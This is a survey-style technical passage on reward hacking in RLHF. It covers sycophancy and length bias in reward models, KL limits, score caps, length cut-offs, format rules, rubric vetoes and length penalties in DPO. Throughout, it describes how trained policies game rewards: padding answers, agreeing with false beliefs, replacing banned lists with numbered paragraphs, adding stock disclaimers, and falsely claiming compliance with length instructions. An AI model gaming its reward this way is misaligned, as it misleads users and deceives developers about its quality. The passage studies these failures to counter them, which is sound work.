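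A tighter limit can make the bias worse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 5% of the correcting responses score 4 and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement falls to 2% at κ = 2 because the few high-scoring corrections dominate. Tightening the limit to κ = 1 raises agreement to 24%. At κ = 0.5 it reaches 35%, above the reference rate, because the average score, which favors agreement, has more influence.

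### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a tilt is with factual questions to which the user adds a mistaken guess or an objection. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to answer accurately and correct the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

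Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger model did not solve the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?"

The two sets of responses may differ in more than agreement, because an instruction to support the user probably also makes a response warmer and less hedged. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the measured tilt could reflect higher rewards for encouraging prose rather than for agreement. Still, the tilt did predict whether best-of-N raised or lowered sycophancy. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model, though this compares only one pair of models.

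If these figures are typical, a tight KL limit curbs the increase in sycophancy on the third or so of prompts where the reward favors agreement, but it also limits improvement on the rest, where the reward favors correction. A developer who looks only at the overall rate of sycophancy could miss both effects.

### Quality against distance

The early evidence for KL budgets comes from Gao and colleagues. They wanted to know how far a policy could move from its starting point before a better score stopped meaning a better response. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons and optimized GPT-3 policies against those models.

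The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is about 7.4.

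Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty used in training. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run. At a given distance, it raised the score from the smaller reward model but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty is mainly a convenient way to choose when to stop.

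Each method also needs its own KL budget. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same quality, so a budget set at the KL distance where best-of-N peaks would be much too small for PPO.

These curves may also fail to reveal a known bias, such as a preference for length. The gold model learned from human ratings, so any preference for length that it picked up counted as true quality. A policy at the peak of the gold curve could already be padding its answers. A developer who picks a KL budget by tracking an overall quality score has the same problem if the judge shares the reward model's bias.

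Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods that don't use a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Under loose KL budgets, quality peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined.

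In DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model serves as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues also regressed this quantity on response length. Length explained more of its variation in the smallest model and in models trained under tighter KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more heavily on simple features, of which length is the most obvious.

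This is evidence against the hope that training under a tight budget improves quality first and changes surface features only later. It does not mean that tight budgets produce longer answers, because the regression measures the share of the change that length accounts for, and the change itself is smaller under a tight budget.

Distance from the reference model is not harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues trained a "pessimistic" reward model to fit the human comparisons while giving low scores to the responses that best-of-N would select. They then ran PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A language model judged how often the resulting summaries beat human-written ones.

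| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The penalty prevented a collapse with the ordinary reward model. With the pessimistic one, the best policy was 114 nats from the reference, so a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats would have excluded it. This shows that a good policy can be far from the reference, but the gain over the ordinary setup was small, and the experiment used only a 1-billion-parameter model.

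### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. They treat the score as the sum of true quality and an error.

Consider a policy that copies the reference except that, with probability 1/t, it gives a response scoring above t. The average score rises by about one point or more, however large t is. If the reference produces such a response with probability P, the cost in KL divergence is approximately

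(1/t) · log(1/(t · P))

Suppose the reference policy's responses score above t with probability P, and a new policy raises the average score by one point by producing such responses about once in every t. If P falls as 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the extra point adds about 0.013 nats of KL divergence at t = 1,000, where P is one in a billion, and about 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If P instead falls as exp(−t), which is not a heavy tail, the increase is about 0.99 nats at t = 1,000 and stays close to that as t grows. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore reach any average score within any KL limit, however small. Its true quality hardly changes, because it differs from the reference in only one response in a thousand or a million. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

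Their proof shows that such policies exist, but they acknowledge that training might not find them. Based on a toy model, they still expect problems if developers cap the KL divergence while errors are heavy-tailed. In that model, once the score is already high, a policy at the cap can raise it further by giving up some quality and using the KL divergence this frees to make its rare exploits more extreme.

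Errors with light tails are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β then raises true quality indefinitely, provided the errors are also independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. Light-tailed errors alone therefore can't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent of quality. For length bias, independence is probably the condition that matters. The tail is light, since an extra paragraph might add half a point to the score but never thousands, but padding can make an answer worse while raising its score.

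Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have light or heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which has light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare exceptions.

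Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with a measure that charges much more for rare responses. They start from a reward whose correlation with the true reward is ρ, measured on the reference policy's responses, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (score gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_ref under the trained policy, minus one. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and training raises the score by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out a fall in the true reward.

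KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself, which makes a large difference for rare responses. Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100. Raising the padded answer from 20% to 65% gives 0.49 and 1.3. The padding is therefore the larger change under KL, but under chi-squared the change to the rare response is larger by a factor of almost 80. Chi-squared should therefore be better at blocking rare exploits, but it still penalizes common padding only lightly.

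Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL as limits on drift in RLHF, using a small reward model for training and a larger one as the true reward. At the best setting for each, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without any limit on drift. Most of the benefit came from limiting drift with either measure. The difference between the two was smaller than the variation among KL runs with different random seeds, although chi-squared gave steadier results.

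### Caps on the score

A cap limits extreme scores more directly than a KL limit does, because it sets a maximum score for any response. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The bound must apply to each response, because if a developer bounds only the average reward, a policy can still reach the maximum with a few enormous scores.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several ways to transform the score r before training uses it:

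- **Clipping** keeps r between μ − s and μ + s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.
- **A ceiling** replaces r with min(r, c), for example with c = 5.
- **A centered sigmoid** uses σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt.
- **A centered log-sigmoid** uses log σ(r − q), where q is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference responses' scores.

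Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that the new response would beat the reference response. A response that would win 95% of the time can therefore gain at most another 0.05. Fu and colleagues usually average this probability over ten reference responses.

They give two reasons for using a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. First, very high scores are the most likely to no longer reflect quality, so the policy should have little incentive to pursue them. Second, large rewards disrupt PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict how much reward is still to come. When returns vary widely, the critic predicts badly and the policy's updates become erratic. Consistent with this, the sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no critic.

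The following table shows, for each cap, how much the training reward increases when a response is padded. In this example, padding adds 0.5 points to the raw score, the reference response scores 3, and scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Raw score before padding | No cap | Clipping (1.5 to 4.5) | Ceiling of 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
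| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Clipping and the ceiling leave the incentive unchanged until the score reaches the limit, then remove it. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid reduce it gradually. The sigmoid's small values near the reference score are partly due to scale. Its slope never exceeds a quarter, so switching to it with the same β cuts the optimization pressure at least fourfold. To test whether the shape of the curve helps, a developer would need to compare the sigmoid with an uncapped reward at a correspondingly higher β.

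The clipping limit also moves with the policy's mean score. If the policy learns to pad its responses and its mean score rises from 3 to 4, the upper limit rises from 4.5 to 5.5, so more padding can raise the reward further. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, as does a sigmoid centered on the reference policy's responses.

With a bounded reward, the KL penalty also limits how far the optimal policy can diverge from the reference policy. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the training objective as the reference policy, so β times its KL divergence can't exceed the reward it gains. With the sigmoid, the reference policy's responses average 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so the gain is at most 0.5 and the divergence at most 0.5/β. At the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used for their main comparison, the limit is 100 nats, which is far too loose to stop a common bias.

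### A bias below the ceiling

Caps do little about a bias that earns moderate reward. Suppose the short answer scores 3 and the padded one 3.41. A ceiling of 5 changes neither score, so the trained policy is the same as without a cap, and at κ = 10 it pads 94% of the time. The sigmoid turns the scores into 0.5 and 0.6, which lowers the padded share to 40% at κ = 10. But the padded answer still scores higher, so its share rises back to 93% if the developer trains harder, at κ = 40.

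A developer could lower the cap until it reduces the padded answer's score. A cap of 3.2 cuts that answer's advantage to 0.2 points and its share at κ = 10 to 65%. A cap of 3 removes the advantage and returns the share to 20%. But an excellent response that would have scored 6 then also scores 3, so the reward gives no advantage to anything better than the short answer.

A ceiling can favor padding over substance even when it is set well above the bias. Suppose a response can reach a ceiling of 5 either by adding a missing step or by adding enough filler. Both versions earn the same reward, so training preserves their relative probabilities under the reference policy. If the reference policy adds filler four times as often as it adds the step, so does the trained policy. Without the ceiling, the version with the added step might have scored higher and become more common.

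Under best-of-N, the sigmoid has no effect because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. A ceiling matters only when at least two sampled responses reach it, and the choice between them then depends on how the developer breaks ties. Choosing the shortest would favor brevity, but that effect would come from the tie-breaking rule rather than the ceiling.

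## Hard rules on the response: length cut-offs, format checks and vetoes

A developer who can detect a biased feature can check every response against a rule about that feature during training, which is more direct than a KL limit or a reward cap. A response that breaks the rule gets zero reward or the lowest reward available, or the developer drops it from the batch. The developer doesn't need to estimate how much the reward model overvalues the feature. But such a rule can leave the policy with little to learn from, and the policy can often satisfy the rule while keeping the flaw.

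### What training learns from a violation

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a developer trains a policy on math problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. A correct answer within the limit earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Of 16 responses to a problem, ten run over the limit, two are short but wrong, and four are short and correct. The four correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. A response of 4,001 tokens gets the same advantage as one of 12,000, so the policy isn't rewarded for shortening a response unless it gets within the limit.

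If all 16 responses run over the limit, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no training signal for that problem. This is common when compliant responses are rare. If each response has a 5% chance of meeting the limit, all 16 break it 44% of the time. At a 1% chance, this rises to 85%. PPO has the same difficulty once its critic has learned to predict the minimum reward.

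A rule also gives the whole response a single score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that rewards of this kind make it hard to assign credit to individual steps because they arrive only at the end. When a long solution gets zero, training makes its useful opening steps less likely, along with the padding that followed.

### Truncation, dropping and a graded zone

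The simplest length rule is truncation, which stops generation at the limit. An automatic checker finds no final answer in the unfinished text and gives the response the same reward as a wrong one. Sound reasoning can therefore lose its reward just for being long.

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tested two alternatives. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, no learned reward model and no KL penalty. Their first alternative was to drop truncated responses from the training loss. This removes the noise, but it does little to discourage length, because the policy loses nothing by running over. (Other researchers had tried omitting long outputs in RLHF with a learned reward in 2023.)

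They then added a penalty that grows over a zone just before the limit:

R_length(y) = 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache

R_length(y) = (L_max − L_cache − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max

R_length(y) = −1, if |y| > L_max

Here |y| is the number of tokens, L_max is the limit of 20,480, and L_cache is the width of the zone, 4,096. The result is added to the reward for correctness. A correct answer of 16,000 tokens keeps its full reward of 1, one of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and one that just fits earns 0. A short wrong answer earns −1, so the policy can't gain reward by giving up a correct solution within the limit to save tokens. A response that runs over without reaching an answer earns −2. The penalty grows with length within the zone, but beyond the limit it is again the same for every violation.

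The researchers added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Training setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + dropping truncated responses | 36% |
| + more room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 38% |
| + graded length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42% |
| + replacing problems whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50% |

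The biggest gain came from replacing problems that provided no training signal. The step before it corrects for how GRPO averages the loss within each response. This averaging makes a token in a 12,000-token response count a third as much as one in a 4,000-token response, which weakens the pressure against long, repetitive text. Each row of the table builds on the previous one, so the gains may depend on the order, and the table doesn't show whether a graded penalty zone is better than dropping overlong responses. It reports accuracy rather than brevity because these length rules were meant to stabilize training.

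### Tightening the limit

A tight limit can leave a large part of the training data useless at first. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with truncation. At the start, all 16 responses earned zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because they all ran over the limit. Later, all 16 were correct and short enough on about 40% of problems. The model adapted to these easy cases and settled at around 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. When the researchers discarded problems where all 16 responses failed or all 16 succeeded, response length fell quickly and then rose again to use the available space.

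Another way to avoid the problem is to lower the limit in stages, so each stage begins with a model whose responses are already fairly short. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used limits of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. After each stage, training continued from the checkpoint with the shortest responses, provided its accuracy on separate problems had fallen by no more than a tenth. The table gives average accuracy and response length on four math benchmarks.

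| Model | Before | Trained directly at 2,000 | Trained in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The first model seems to have improved with no drawback, but it had never been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary improvement from training may have hidden the loss caused by the limit. The other two had already been through reinforcement learning, and they lost 2.5 and 3.2 points with the staged schedule. Staging helped both small models but not the large one.

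Every average in the last two columns is above 2,000 tokens because Hou and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 at test time. On AIME 2024, the first model averaged 5,631 tokens after the full schedule. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason at length when a problem is hard. Another possible reason is that the model rarely produced a compliant response to the hardest problems in training, so it learned little about shortening its responses to them. Either way, a developer who needs responses under 2,000 tokens has to enforce the limit in deployment too.

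In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler method. They had a model generate solutions, then trained it only on those that were correct and within the length limit. Dropping the rest shortens responses here because every remaining example is a positive one, and raising its probability lowers that of the long alternatives. Across five math benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens, and it lost half a point of accuracy. Liu and colleagues had cut length by over 70% with plain truncation and recovered the lost accuracy. They concluded that the optimization method matters more than the exact shape of the length penalty.

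However, training can collapse if responses become too short. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes runs where this happened once responses were about 1.6 times shorter than at the start. The reasoning had become too short to support an answer, so the reward was close to random, and the model eventually wrote repetitive text up to the maximum length. Zhao and colleagues shortened responses almost fivefold without such a collapse, so the limit evidently varies with the model and the training method.

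The right length limit also varies with the problem. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single limit left roughly 52% of problems without a usable signal. Setting each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers reduced that to about 1%. Yet the best version trained on this signal shortened responses by only 4.5%, against 5.9% for a plain length penalty, though it was more accurate (83.0% against 80.3%).

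*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) recovers some signal by checking the same solution at several cut-off points. The policy gains reward when extra tokens turn a wrong answer into a right one and loses reward when they do the reverse.

### Length limits with a biased reward model

Nearly all these limits are used for tasks with verifiable answers, where the developer soon notices if brevity is hurting accuracy. This is harder to notice in ordinary chat, where the judge of quality may share the reward model's bias toward long answers. Zhao and colleagues also say they could remove the KL penalty only because a program can check both correctness and length; the penalty is still useful when the reward is learned.

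A length cut-off penalizes overlong math solutions automatically, because a solution cut off before its final answer fails the check. In chat, the developer has to assign truncated responses a low reward explicitly, because a response cut off at 512 tokens may still have three good paragraphs and a high score from the reward model. A reward of zero may not be low enough. If the reward model scores the complete responses to a prompt between −4 and −1, a truncated response with a reward of zero ranks above all of them.

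A reward model usually gives different scores to compliant responses, which removes some of the difficulty with sparse signals. But the bias still applies below the limit. Suppose the short answer in the earlier two-answer example has 150 words and the padded one has 300. With a limit of 400 words, the policy still pads 94% of the time at κ = 10. A limit of 250 words rules out that padded answer, but the policy can then pad to 249 words, and it can no longer give a 300-word answer to a question that needs one.

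Developers use length limits outside mathematics. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a token budget that varies by type of task. Responses over the budget are cut off and penalized. The report credits the budget with making responses more concise but doesn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the training. Setting a budget for each type of task seems more sensible than setting one limit for all of them, because a legal question needs a longer answer than a greeting.

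### Rules on lists, bold text and emojis

Format bias became a research subject of its own with *From Lists to Emojis*, in which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested which formatting features make models prefer a response. They collected responses with a given feature, removed only that feature, and had several models choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

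| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX retrained against other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

The last two rows show that retraining against other biases had side effects, reducing the preference for bold text and increasing the preference for lists. The emoji column shows that a rule has to fit the particular reward model. A ban on emojis would correct a strong bias in GPT-4 Turbo, but FsfairX already penalizes emojis, so a policy trained with it would gain little from using them.

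Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed the formatted responses. Adding examples that favored lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the win rate of lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of examples favoring bold text raised the win rate of bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with PPO, or with repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses, amplified these preferences more than policies trained with a single round of DPO.

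Zhang and colleagues argue that deleting formatted examples is not enough, partly because bold text still won 57.5% of the time after deletion. With only 200 test pairs, that is weak evidence of a remaining bias, and in a second experiment deletion brought bold text down to 49%. The stronger objection is that deletion removed 57% of the comparisons in the second experiment, and the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. Retraining with an added loss that separated format from quality brought both win rates close to 50% and kept safety accuracy at 82.9%.

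A rule on the response doesn't change the preference data. A short program can find list markers, bold text and emojis with almost no errors, at least outside computer code, where an asterisk may mean multiplication. But the program detects only markup, so a policy that can't use bullet points might start one-sentence paragraphs with "First", "Second" and "Third", which looks about as orderly to the reader and has much the same effect on the reward model's score. A rule against lists also blocks the numbered steps that someone assembling a shelf would want, so the developer has to decide which types of prompt the rule applies to.

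Newer training methods often leave formatting decisions to a judging model. One of Kimi K2's criteria discourages long lists "unless specifically required", which allows lists when they are needed but depends on the judging model's own formatting preferences. Programs handle the clearer cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can verify, and treats repetitive text and switching between languages as critical violations.

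### Vetoes in rubric-based rewards

Rubrics extend response rules to qualities that no program can count, by having a judging model decide which criteria on a list a response meets. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, an early example from 2024, a language model checked whether short statements about each response were true, such as that a refusal was judgmental. OpenAI then added a weighted sum of the results to the reward model's score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) likewise recommends including negative criteria, or pitfalls, for frequent or serious errors.

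In a weighted sum, a violation is a penalty that other merits can outweigh. Suppose a response scores 0.9 but exploits a known flaw, and the rubric deducts 0.2 for that. It still beats an honest response with a score of 0.6. To prevent this, *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by the result of each anti-exploit check:

r_veto = r · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_n

Each s is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails, so one failure reduces the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, has a similar veto that also cancels the credit for a correct final answer.

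*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, gets the same effect by subtraction. It deducts 1 for every failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to zero. The ordinary score lies between 0 and 1, so a single failure always reduces it to zero. This is easy to do with rubrics because their scores have a known maximum, unlike those of most reward models.

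*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gentler veto. If a detector finds a known exploit in an image, the preference reward is capped at zero, and negative rewards stay unchanged. A flagged image that would have scored 1.2 therefore gets 0, which is still higher than the score of an unflagged image at −0.5. The researchers gave no bonus for avoiding exploits because a bonus could lead the policy to optimize for the detector's approval.

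Vetoes are also sensitive to the detector's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten vetoes and each wrongly flags 2% of good responses. If the errors are independent, about 18% of good responses lose their entire reward. The same errors would do much less harm if each flag led to a small deduction instead. Adding a veto for every exploit that turns up could therefore do a lot of harm unless the detectors are very accurate.

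### Kimi K2's ban on praise

Moonshot AI used rubrics to discourage flattery in Kimi K2. During training, the model itself acted as the critic, comparing pairs of responses against a set of criteria. An appendix to the *Kimi K2* report (2025) lists two bans intended to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request.

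These bans are less strict than a veto. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, developers can mark a criterion as mandatory, but the critic may still weigh that criterion against its own judgment. This gives some protection against absurd results, but a response the critic otherwise rates highly enough may still score well despite containing a compliment.

Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should when a question is ambiguous or open. The rules also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and another criterion favors a single clear answer. This effect would be bias substitution, similar to the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found after a length penalty. Moonshot AI gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

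Kimi K2's developers also expected the policy to fake compliance. For tasks with explicit length or style instructions, they check the response itself and add a separate test for false claims of compliance. Without these checks, a judge that reads "here is your 100-word summary" might accept a summary of 180 words.

### Measuring the flaw itself

A rule works when it measures the flaw itself or something very close to it. A token count comes close to measuring excessive length, because a policy can't write a long response with few tokens. It is less suitable for detecting padding, since a short answer can be padded and a long one can be dense. A list of banned phrases misses most sycophancy, because a policy can drop every compliment and still tell users that their false beliefs are correct.

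| Flaw | Rule | How a response can pass and keep the flaw | What the rule may wrongly block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive length | Token limit | Padding up to the limit | A full answer to a hard question |
| Heavy formatting | No lists or bold text | Numbered points written out as short paragraphs | Assembly instructions |
| Opening praise | Banned opening phrases | Praise in the second sentence | A compliment that the user asked for |
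| Agreement with false beliefs | Banned phrases of agreement | Building on the false belief without comment | Agreement with a true belief |
| Careless medical advice | Required referral to a doctor | A stock disclaimer at the end | A direct answer to a harmless question |

The last row comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares a model before and after training on rubrics, using one judge that follows the rubric and three that don't use one. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both the rubric judge and the other judges had a clear preference, the rubric judge favored the trained model while most of the others favored the original.

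*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a particular medical fact. Training raised the share of these that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the model did worse on criteria about what to leave out. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated its completeness 1.07 points higher, its conciseness 2.91 points lower and its factual correctness 0.85 points lower. Some safety criteria required advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy with a stock disclaimer, whatever the patient's risk.

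Fixing this requires changing those safety criteria or the way criteria are added up. Turning the safety criteria into vetoes or using a more accurate judge would not help, because a response with the disclaimer does meet them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to a fixed reward for each criterion, which lets a policy meet the easy ones and skip the one that matters. It proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a response meets the whole group, so a disclaimer alone would earn nothing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training starts. It also describes another method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. Leaving out a veto would let the policy earn reward for the behavior it bans, so a developer would probably want to keep the vetoes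 in at every step.

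## Penalties for length and agreement

Unlike a cut-off, a graded penalty rewards every small reduction in an unwanted feature, but the developer has to choose its weight as well as a way to measure the feature. When penalizing length, nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the weight. Agreement with a false belief is also hard to measure, and no weight can make up for a detector that misses much of it.

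### What an extra token costs

Longer responses can account for most of the apparent gain from training. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after PPO to measure how much of the gain didn't come from length. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long-form answers, 2% of the gain remained. This figure is rough because few trained answers were as short as the untrained ones. But a policy trained only to maximize length did about as well in simulated preference tests as one trained on the reward model.

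The table shows four ways to penalize length. ℓ is a response's length in tokens, s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, L is a typical length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the responses sampled for the same prompt. The developer sets α and c.

| Form | What training uses | Cost of 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant price | r − α · ℓ | 100α points on every prompt |
| Price scaled by spread | r − c · s · ℓ/L | A fixed fraction of the rewards' standard deviation |
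| Length term in DPO | α times the difference in length, inside the loss | 100α points in the reward that the loss implies |
| Multiplicative rescaling | r / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄) | A share of the reward, smaller where answers are usually long |

A constant length penalty is simple, but it applies equally to every token. In the earlier example, 150 words of padding raised the score by 0.41 points, so a penalty of about 0.0027 points per word cancels the bias. On a question that needs 450 extra words, the same penalty subtracts 1.23 points, whether or not the reward model overvalued those words. The policy may then omit them or turn to another feature that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues' policy, for example, became overconfident under a length penalty.

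A constant length penalty coefficient also has to change whenever the reward model's scale does, whereas one scaled by the spread of rewards adjusts automatically. However, the spread in a batch also reflects differences between prompts. If coding answers score around 5 and medical answers around −5, the resulting wide spread makes the length penalty needlessly large. Measuring the spread among responses to the same prompt avoids this.

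A penalty on total length can also affect which part of a response grows. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty for a model that reasons before it answers. Without the penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because the policy was padding the part that earned the reward. With the penalty, both parts grew moderately, and the answers were shorter than without it.

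### The length term in direct preference optimization

DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore moved the price into the training loss. They take the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, replace the reward r with r − αℓ, and solve for r:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α · ℓ + β · log Z(x)

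The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the new loss, in which w marks the preferred response and l the rejected one:

−log σ(β · log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) + α · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l))

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer. The length term is then 1, which alone predicts a 73% chance that raters prefer that response. At the start of training, this pair pushes the policy about half as hard as in ordinary DPO, because length already explains much of the choice. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the pair pushes almost one and a half times as hard.

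Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons. In the dialogue set, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Despite this small difference, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. When they added the length term, answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's.

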